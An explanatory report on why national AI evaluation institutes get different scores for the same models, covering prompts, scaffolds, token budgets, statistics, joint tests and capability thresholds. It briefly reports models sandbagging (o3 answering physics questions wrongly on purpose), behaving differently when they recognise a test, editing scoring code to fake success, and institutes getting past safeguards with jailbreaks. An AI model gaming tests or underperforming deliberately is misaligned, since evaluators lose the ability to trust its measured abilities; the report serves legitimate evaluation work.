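CAISI combines scores from different tasks with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ−δ)</sup>), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Two institutes could use this method to put their results on one scale if they shared some tasks or had tested some of the same models. They would still need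 similar test settings, which is why CAISI holds token budgets and tools constant.

### Prompt and language

GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The prompt contains instructions to give an explanation, a short final answer and a level of confidence, but no mathematics. A foreign institute that wrote its own prompt could therefore have reported lower scores for the same model.

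Using one prompt for every model doesn't fully solve this problem, because it may suit some models better than others. In its July guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network (NAAIMES) says testers should always grade answers in the same way, but how far they standardise prompts and settings depends on their purpose. Testers who want to know the most that each model can do may need a different prompt for each. To keep the comparison fair, they would have to spend similar effort on every model and record that effort.

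The test language must match too. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a 2024 pilot by the network's members in which an American open-weight model did better in English than in any other language. A British institute testing in English and a Chinese one testing in Chinese could therefore get different scores from the same model. They could also disagree about its safeguards, which may work better in one language than in another.

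### Tools

Testers connect a model to a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools, carries out its commands, manages its memory and determines when it stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found differences of up to 28 points between scaffolds for one model on a test of general assistance. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on harder tasks.

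Other experiments found much smaller effects on scores. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, measured differences of 0 to 8 points, most of them too small to distinguish from chance, but the number of tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiment, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. These differences in token use may partly explain the disagreement about scores. A wasteful scaffold costs more money but solves about as many tasks when testers allow plenty of tokens, while under a tight limit it runs out and its score falls.

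The scaffold's effect also depends on the benchmark. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks and measured whether different scaffolds put models in the same order. Agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Adding tasks helped little. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking is M/(M + S/k), where M is the variation between models, S is the variation from some scaffolds suiting some models better, and k is the number of scaffolds. If M and S are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.75 with three. Two institutes that each use only their own scaffold could therefore get stable rankings that differ from each other.

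The computers used to run a test can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that hardware settings can change coding scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models.

### Attempts and computing budget

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, the chance of seeing at least one success is 10% with one attempt, 41% with five and 65% with ten. A statement that a model "can complete" an attack therefore means little unless it gives the number of attempts.

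Average scores also vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on programming tasks. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and scores still varied when they turned off the usual source of randomness in a model's answers.

Some testers also let a model submit several answers within one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, found that this raised scores by 6 points on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. On the exam, the gain was 25 points when testers told the model whether each answer was right and 9 points when they didn't. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether an intrusion worked, but less realistic for planning a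 biological attack.

The token limit can matter even more. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. It also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, this horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

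Testers can't correct for different token limits with one conversion factor, because newer models gain more from extra tokens and scores on some tests barely change. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and the score rose by only 0.3 points. Even close partners use different limits. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow cyber tasks in July 2026, while CAISI allowed DeepSeek's model 1 million on its capture-the-flag tasks and weighted some kinds of token differently when counting them. UK AISI recommends reporting how the score changes with the token limit, so that readers can compare two models at the same number of tokens.

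### Human baselines

A time horizon also depends on which people are timed to set the scale. If one institute times specialists who finish a task in two hours and another times generalists who need four, the second institute will report a horizon twice as long for the same model performance. UK AISI also has to decide whether its human subjects may use the internet, how much time they get and whether they have an incentive to do well.

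The same problem affects uplift studies. Suppose that in each of two countries, half of the participants who use Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, complete a laboratory planning task. In the first country, the comparison group can search the internet, and 40% succeed. In the second, the comparison group cannot search the internet, and 20% succeed. The measured uplift is 10 percentage points in the first country and 30 in the second, although participants using Heron did equally well in both.

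### Grading and reporting

Grading errors can be as large as the differences between models. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples found by reading the logs of what models did during tests. METR, an independent evaluator, underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% because of a scoring bug. Overly strict grading on a test of reproducing scientific results led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Scores can also be too high, because some models found the answers to cybersecurity challenges in online blogs and others changed the scoring code to report a success.

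When a simple program cannot check the answer to a question, testers often use a second AI model to grade it. Two institutes may mark the same answer differently if they use different grading models or instructions. NAAIMES recommends that testers check a sample of these marks against human judgement.

Reports can also make equal results look different. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives standard errors, while its joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 gives 95% confidence intervals, which extend about twice as far from the score. The reports also give different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a public test of 41 software weaknesses. CAISI reported 21.4% on 8 July 2026, and the joint report of 23 July gave 24% without explaining the change. The gap is small, but outsiders can't tell whether it came from the settings, the grading or chance.

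### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that a model tries equally hard in each test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which leading models, when asked, distinguished tests from real use with accuracy well above chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group, which showed that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when researchers inserted it.

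A model may also do badly on a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions, so it should answer incorrectly. China's TC260 gives similar warnings in Framework 3.0, so all three countries share the concern.

If one institute's cyber range looks artificial and another's looks like a real company's network, Heron might hold back in one and not in the other, and the scores would differ for that reason. The testers couldn't correct for this by adding a few points, because the effect of test awareness varies in size and direction between models. Using the same range might make the scores match, but both could be equally misleading.

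Reading a model's written reasoning only partly helps testers tell whether it has recognised a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. Researchers are studying this with models trained to add a harmless marker to their code whenever they think they are being tested. The marker reveals the recognition even if the model doesn't write about it. Ordinary models have no such marker, and NAAIMES treats measuring unspoken awareness as an unsolved problem. For now, it asks testers to report any awareness a model expresses.

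### What the International Network has agreed

In February 2026 the network's members set out eight areas of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- Testers should state the purpose of an evaluation before they start.
- They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should decide whether they want a model's best performance or its typical performance, and choose the settings to match.
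- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
- They should estimate uncertainty and design tests that reflect real conditions.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

The members left open whether every evaluation needs a risk model, what testers should do first when resources are short, what information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system instead of the model alone. The consensus, which NIST called "preliminary", sets no token limit, number of attempts or standard scaffold, so it does not by itself make scores comparable.

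The July guidance is more specific. As a rule of thumb, it advises testers to use a handful of tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. But it covers only automated tests of language models. It excludes the interpretation of results, as well as tests of safeguards, AI agents and human uplift, which governments rely on to judge whether a model can attack a network or help someone make a weapon. Many of its practices also apply to agents, which the members plan to work on next.

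China did not help write the guidance, which builds on an American draft that CAISI published for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST has also announced that CAISI will advocate for US interests in the network. Chinese testers could still use the advice, but Beijing may not regard it as a neutral standard.

### Two scores for one model

Even when the settings match perfectly, two test results can still differ by chance. Suppose Institute A and Institute B each give Heron a separate sample of 100 cyber tasks, and the two samples are equally difficult. Heron solves 62% of A's tasks and 70% of B's.

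The standard error of a success rate p measured on n independent tasks is √(p(1−p)/n). For Institute A it is √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or 4.9 points. For Institute B it is √(0.70 × 0.30/100), or 4.6 points. Because the samples are separate, the standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 4.6²), or 6.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives about −5 to +21 points for the 8-point gap. The interval includes zero, so the institutes have no good evidence that their tests differ. If Heron's true success rate were 66% at both, they would see a gap of 8 points or more about one time in four.

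Suppose both governments require extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 65%. Institute A clears Heron and Institute B doesn't, although neither has made a mistake. If Heron's true rate were 66%, the two institutes would reach opposite verdicts almost half the time. The governments could avoid this conflict by agreeing to require safeguards unless the whole 95% interval is below 65%. A's interval runs from about 52% to 72% and B's from 61% to 79%, so both results would lead to safeguards. This rule would also require safeguards for more models whose true rate is below 65%.

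The institutes also cannot conclude that their tests agree, because the interval includes a difference of 20 points. To show agreement, they must decide how large a difference they can tolerate. If they choose 5 points, a common test of equivalence requires the 90% interval for the difference to lie entirely between −5 and +5. This keeps the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5%.

The institutes also want a 90% chance of passing if there is no true difference. The number of tasks that each one needs is

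n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 2p(1−p) / 0.05²

With p at 66%, the formula gives about 1,900 independent tasks per institute. The formula uses 1.645 twice, for the 5% risk of a false pass and for the 90% chance of a correct pass. Running the same 100 tasks 19 times would not be enough, because repeated attempts at a task are not independent tasks. Current cyber tests are much smaller. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, and CAISI's collection of capture-the-flag challenges has 285.

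The institutes need fewer tasks if they both use the same ones, because a hard task is then hard for both and its difficulty cancels out. Only tasks on which they get different outcomes add to the uncertainty. In the formula, the share of such tasks replaces 2p(1−p), which is about 45% here. The institutes need about 870 tasks if their outcomes differ on 20% of them, and about 430 if they differ on 10%.

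Shared tasks also make real differences easier to find. Suppose both institutes had used the same 100 tasks, and Heron had solved ten of them only at Institute B and two only at Institute A. The gap would still be 8 points, but its 95% interval would run from about +1 to +15, so the institutes would have reason to look for a difference in their settings. But any agreement or disagreement would apply only to those tasks, and the institutes would have to be willing to share them.

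Setting tasks aside for tuning makes the shortage worse. If Institute A followed the network's rule of thumb with its 100 tasks, it would have 20 to 30 left for the final score, and the standard error would roughly double. Better statistical methods can recover some precision. NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that methods that estimate each question's difficulty measure uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods do.

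### The record that should accompany a result

NAAIMES asks testers to keep full logs and record the model version, provider, exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ministry for innovation and industry (ISED), adds the test's purpose and limitations and any conflicts of interest. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint paper from UK AISI and CAISI, also lists the agent's tools, its limits and the error messages it received. The table combines these into a minimum record, with invented entries for Heron's ten attempts at The Last Ones.

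| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether Heron can take over a small company's network without human help |
| Tester's interests | Government institute; the developer provided access but no money |
| Model | Exact version and date; 16-bit parameters; run by the developer |
| Safeguards | Separate filters off; trained refusals active |
| Tasks | The Last Ones, with version number; 32 steps; private; not used for tuning |
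| Prompt and language | Full text attached; English |
| Tools and hardware | Scaffold name and version; command line and Python; no internet; memory and time limits |
| Attempts and feedback | Ten separate attempts; Heron learns only whether it has finished |
| Computing budget | 100 million tokens per attempt, including reasoning; scores also given at 10 and 30 million |
| Human baseline | About 20 hours for an expert; an estimate, not a timed trial |
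| Grading | Automatic check of each step; staff read all ten transcripts |
| Result | Two complete attacks in ten attempts (95% interval 3% to 56%); 19 steps on average |
| Possible distortions | Number of refusals, shortcuts and remarks about being in a test |
| Limitations | No active defenders; no penalty for setting off alarms |
| Logs | Full logs kept; named partners may inspect them |

Some entries will be too dangerous to share in full. ISED suggests that testers who withhold sensitive tasks should explain how they created and checked them, and perhaps supply artificial examples. A foreign institute could then judge what the test measured, but it would need the real tasks to repeat the test.

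## What joint and parallel tests have shown

American, British and Singaporean government testers have run the same tests on one model and published their scores side by side, but the tests covered only school mathematics and reading comprehension. The best evidence on cyberattacks comes from American and British institutes' tests of the same Chinese models, though each institute used different tasks. No Chinese institute appears to have published a dangerous-capability result for the same model, task and settings as an American or British result.

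### The first joint tests by America and Britain

The American and British governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI testing in April 2024. They planned to align their methods, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. By the end of the year, UK AISI and US AISI (the US AI Safety Institute, later CAISI) had tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the developers released them.

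The institutes worked together on methods and interpretation, but each used its own tasks. In cybersecurity, US AISI used 40 public hacking challenges. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and highlighted its results at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years' experience. The scores are therefore not directly comparable, but both institutes also tested several older models, so readers can check whether the models rank in the same order on both sets of tasks. The table combines the two institutes' scores from *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

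| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI, hacking challenges solved | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK AISI, apprentice-level challenges solved | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US AISI, average improvement of a machine-learning model | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK AISI, software engineering tasks solved | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK AISI, general reasoning tasks solved | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

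The American and British cyber tests gave opposite results for both Claude and o1. Claude did slightly worse than the best comparison model in the American test and better in the British one, while o1 did the reverse.

Chance could explain much of the difference between the American and British results. According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), o1 solved every American challenge that any comparison model solved, and four that the upgraded Claude did not. If the two models were equally good, all four differences would favour the same model one time in eight. The British institute considered o1's lower scores to be within the margin of error.

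The two sets of tasks may also test different skills. Three challenges that only o1 solved in the American test were about cryptography, and the institutes found that o1 generally performed about as well as the older models except in cryptography.

The British figures are also inconsistent. The technical report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in its summary, which would tie with Claude, and as 36% in its detailed results. It counts 13 tasks at this level, but no whole number of successes gives 36%, since four would be 31% and five would be 38%. The upgraded Claude's score at UK AISI also changed, from 36% in the November report to 46% in the December one, although both reports describe a set of 47 challenges with the same split between public and private tasks. A foreign government using these figures would need the result of each task to tell which were right.

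The institutes agreed more clearly about safeguards. US AISI tested one version of Claude's safeguards and got past them in most cases with publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. UK AISI routinely got past the safeguards it tested with a mix of public and private jailbreaks. Both institutes later tested successive versions of Anthropic's system for blocking jailbreaks before it went into use, as described in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Finding a way past a safeguard requires less agreement on method than measuring an ability, because a single successful attack shows a weakness.

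### The same questions in three countries

The International Network's pilot of October and November 2024 came closer to a true repetition. US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The American team also ran a third benchmark in 14 languages.

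The teams met weekly and recorded their settings, such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers. They used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company of the same name.

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples. Yet Singapore first scored 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The teams exchanged code and logs and found they had used different token limits and different rules for extracting the final answer. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British and American scores were still 1.6 points apart, about twice the standard error of the difference, so a small difference in method may have remained.

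The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0. The F1 score used here gives partial credit when the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Team | Prompt | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |

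The American team had spent extra time improving its prompt. These scores measure what the model does with different amounts of help, so none of them is wrong. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggested reporting the range of scores across prompts and agreeing on methods before testing starts.

The pilot shows that institutes can trace a disagreement to its cause when they share everything, but not that they could do so when testing for a dangerous ability. The teams chose GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 to practise working together, knowing that both were probably too easy to tell good models apart. They also used an open-weight model and public questions, so they had nothing to keep secret. A disagreement about a biological weapons test would be harder to settle if one team could not show the others its questions or the model's answers.

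### Languages and agents

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the network's next two exercises. The second tested how well two open-weight models follow safety rules in ten languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants.

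The third joint exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The testers took their tasks from public benchmarks and focused on problems of method rather than on how dangerous the models were.

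The published participant lists for these two exercises do not name the United States, although it remained a member of the network. The network's only published exercise on hacking agents therefore does not allow a comparison between American and British testers. The network does not seem to have published a joint test in 2026, when it concentrated on guidance for evaluators. Britain and the United States instead carried out cyber testing of Kimi K3 as a pair.

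### Why open weights can be tested without permission

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and test it in private. CAISI downloaded the GLM-5.2 weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, so Z.ai could not refuse access, supply a weaker version or see the test questions. Another institute could download the same files a year later and check the result.

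A closed model runs on computers the developer controls, so outsiders send it questions through the developer's service. The developer can filter the questions, change the model or close the account. CAISI and UK AISI avoid some of these limits through their agreements with developers. A foreign institute without an agreement gets only the access ordinary customers get, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China.

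This makes testing lopsided. American and British institutes can measure nearly everything a Chinese open-weight model can do, while a Chinese institute that manages to get access to a closed American model has to test it with its public safeguards in place. Those safeguards can hide what the model can do. Chinese institutes can test American open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 as freely as anyone else, but those are not the strongest American models.

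The tests of Kimi K3 show how much access to a model's weights matters. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a selected set of cyber tests. Moonshot then released the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI had said it would wait for the weights before running the full set of tests it gives other open-weight models.

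### Chinese models tested in America and Britain

CAISI has evaluated several leading Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Two months later, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and it tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI.

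UK AISI separately tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* These tests are the best available check on whether two governments reach the same conclusion about a dangerous capability.

| Model | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier | Similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks; similar to Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older, on The Last Ones |
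| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability similar to GPT-5, released eight months earlier; 32% on capture-the-flag challenges, against 46% for Opus 4.6 | Similar to Opus 4.5, five months older, on narrow cyber tasks; weaker than Sonnet 4.5, seven months older, on The Last Ones |

UK AISI and CAISI both chose Opus 4.6 as the closest match for GLM-5.2's cybersecurity skills. UK AISI gave the model 70 of its own tasks, with five attempts at each. CAISI combined results from several benchmarks, including ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Their agreement is more reassuring than if they had used the same tasks, because a flaw in one set is less likely to explain it.

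The match is rough, however. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges and Opus 4.6 solved 46%, though chance could explain the gap. Two institutes can agree that two models are similar and still disagree about whether either has crossed a particular threshold.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro is compatible with UK AISI's estimate of five months because the two cover different tasks. CAISI's figure covers mathematics, science, programming, abstract reasoning and hacking, while UK AISI's covers only narrow hacking tasks. UK AISI found a larger gap on longer attacks, so the choice of tasks changed the result within UK AISI about as much as it did between the two institutes.

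A lag in months can also hide the size of a capability gap. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10<sup>460/400</sup>). If DeepSeek's model could solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time.

Cost can matter to an attacker as much as ability. UK AISI estimated that an attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The price of one attempt with Opus would therefore buy about 70 with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts might not help if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

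The Kimi K3 assessment shows how easily a score can mislead when it is reported outside the institute. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. But the joint assessment's 32% came from ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all concern one piece of software, the V8 engine in Google's Chrome browser. The benchmark also gives credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without ever reaching the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

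On The Last Ones, the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. The best of the American models completed the test in six or seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI published these as shared results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two institutes would have got the same scores working alone.

### American models tested in China

Chinese researchers have published several evaluations that include American models. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory's first frontier-risk report sorted models into green, yellow and red zones of increasing risk. No model reached the red zone, and none reached the yellow zone for cyber offence. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone.

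Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracks models from Chinese, American and European developers in four areas: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its overall risk ratings combine what a model can do with how well its safeguards hold, so they are hard to compare with a CAISI capability score. Beijing-AISI's ForesightSafety Bench covers a much wider range of risks, from privacy to catastrophe, and mostly measures whether a model responds safely. A model that is able to carry out dangerous requests could therefore still score well by refusing them.

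Other Chinese tests cover only Chinese models or remain private. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a CAICT study of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. CAICT rated two of them as high risk, partly because people without expertise could often get complete attack code from them. This criterion is close to what American and British testers call uplift. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for cyber offence and self-replication, but has not published the results.

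The two sides already have some test material in common. The risk framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI recommends LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, and US AISI used part of LAB-Bench to test o1. A shared benchmark would make it fairly easy to arrange a comparison in which both sides used the same model, questions and settings.

The closest match to a parallel US-China test comes from CAISI, an American institute, repeating a test that Chinese developers had run on their own models. CAISI reproduced the scores that DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro and Z.ai reported for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. So a Chinese and an American organisation can get the same score for the same model on a public multiple-choice test. CAISI could not make this comparison for GLM-5.2's hacking ability, because Z.ai had published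 no cyber scores for the model.

Moonshot published cyber test results for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company had removed hacking material from the training data, and the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without that change, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot published the weights in November, so a foreign institute could now run its own tests on the model. But it would need Moonshot's benchmark to confirm those scores, and the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has not offered, to measure the effect of the filtering.

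### Do institutes favour their own country's models?

Critics suspect that national institutes choose tests on which domestic models do well. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows the American lead over China widening, with an index from the private testing firm Artificial Analysis, which shows a roughly constant gap. CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek gives the suspicion some support, because it also covered censorship and the spread of Chinese models abroad, which have more to do with national competition than with cyberattacks or weapons.

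CAISI's main defence is that it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results, so it couldn't have dropped a test because the model did well on it. The original choice could still have been biased, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench, on which the model did especially badly. But DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report, and had at least as much reason to pick favourable ones.

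CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers, which it could have left out if it only wanted to make Chinese models look bad. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after finding in 2025 that DeepSeek lagged on cost. In its tests, none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked an agent based on GLM-5.2.

The British results are probably the strongest reply, since UK AISI used its own tasks and reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. But Britain is a close American ally and its institute works with CAISI, so Beijing may not accept it as neutral. UK AISI also acknowledges that it probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

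UK AISI found that open-weight models were catching up, CAISI's chart showed Chinese models falling behind, and Artificial Analysis showed little change. All three trends could be accurate for the abilities tested, because UK AISI measured hacking while the other two combined several kinds of ability.

It is also unclear which results are flattering, because a high hacking score makes a model look advanced in a technology race but dangerous in a safety review. A Chinese institute could embarrass an American developer by accurately reporting that the developer's model was the best at breaking into networks. Readers therefore need to know both the institute's country and the claim it is using the score to support.

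Chinese tests face the same suspicion, particularly if they combine checks for dangerous abilities with checks for political content, which Chinese developers have trained their models to handle according to local rules. In the November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference, a group co-led by Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI asked for evidence that is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". The group also assessed 24 countries and found that most were weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions.

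### Where the evidence on dangerous abilities is thin

The exercises with the most closely matched methods used the least dangerous tasks. Joint work on school mathematics showed that institutes can find and correct a difference in their test settings. The parallel tests of GLM-5.2 support a stronger conclusion, that two allied governments can roughly agree on how one model's hacking ability compares with another's. Neither exercise shows that they would agree on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

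There are no published biology results to compare between any of the three countries, even Britain and the United States. US AISI reported that o1, without outside tools, did worse than human experts on every part of LAB-Bench that the institute used except questions about tables in research papers. The upgraded Claude sometimes beat the experts when it could use biology software. UK AISI declined to publish its biology findings for either model. The two institutes may have compared their results in private, but other governments cannot know whether the results agreed. LAB-Bench tests ordinary research skills, which are only part of what an attacker would need.

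The most advanced cyber results come from a single institute, UK AISI. In December 2026, it published tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much better defences than The Last Ones and no planned route of attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target part of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

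The cyber range on which UK AISI tested OpenAI's models had no human defenders, and a mistake in its router settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. A second institute might get a lower success rate on a corrected copy of the range. To repeat the test, it would also need OpenAI's cooperation, because UK AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled. Chinese testers have neither the range nor those versions of the models, so they would have to trust the British result without checking it.

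## How capability thresholds differ, and how one can be translated into another

Suppose British and Chinese officials both trusted the finding that Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. They could still disagree about whether to act, because developers and governments have written their thresholds in different terms. Some thresholds are based on what a model can do, and others on how much it helps an attacker, how much harm it would probably cause, or how much computation went into training it. Converting one kind of threshold into another requires assumptions about attackers and how the developer releases the model. Some evidence supports those assumptions for cyberattacks, but very little supports them for biological weapons.

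### The promise made in Seoul

The developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments include no unit of measurement, common limit or outside judge, so each company decides what is intolerable and how to detect it. Because the thresholds apply to risk after mitigation, a company can also release a very capable model if it considers its safeguards good enough.

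METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published company policies. None comes from a Chinese developer, although Z.ai signed the AI safety commitments in Seoul. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. That paper is the most detailed attempt so far to put the companies' limits on one scale.

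### How the frameworks are worded

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, based on what a model can do. In general, a High model could widen existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model could open entirely new routes and also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal.

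Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework bases its thresholds on consequences. A model crosses the cyber threshold when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. To judge this, testers need to know how many attackers would use the model and what damage they would do, as well as the model's capability score.

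Anthropic's policy defines its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons by uplift. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks in July 2026. An earlier version described the worrying abilities but did not set an exact threshold, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category.

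An uplift threshold also needs a baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the model with the tools available in 2021. If a company compared each new model with the chatbots already on the market, the measured uplift could be small for every release even as the total help available to an attacker kept growing.

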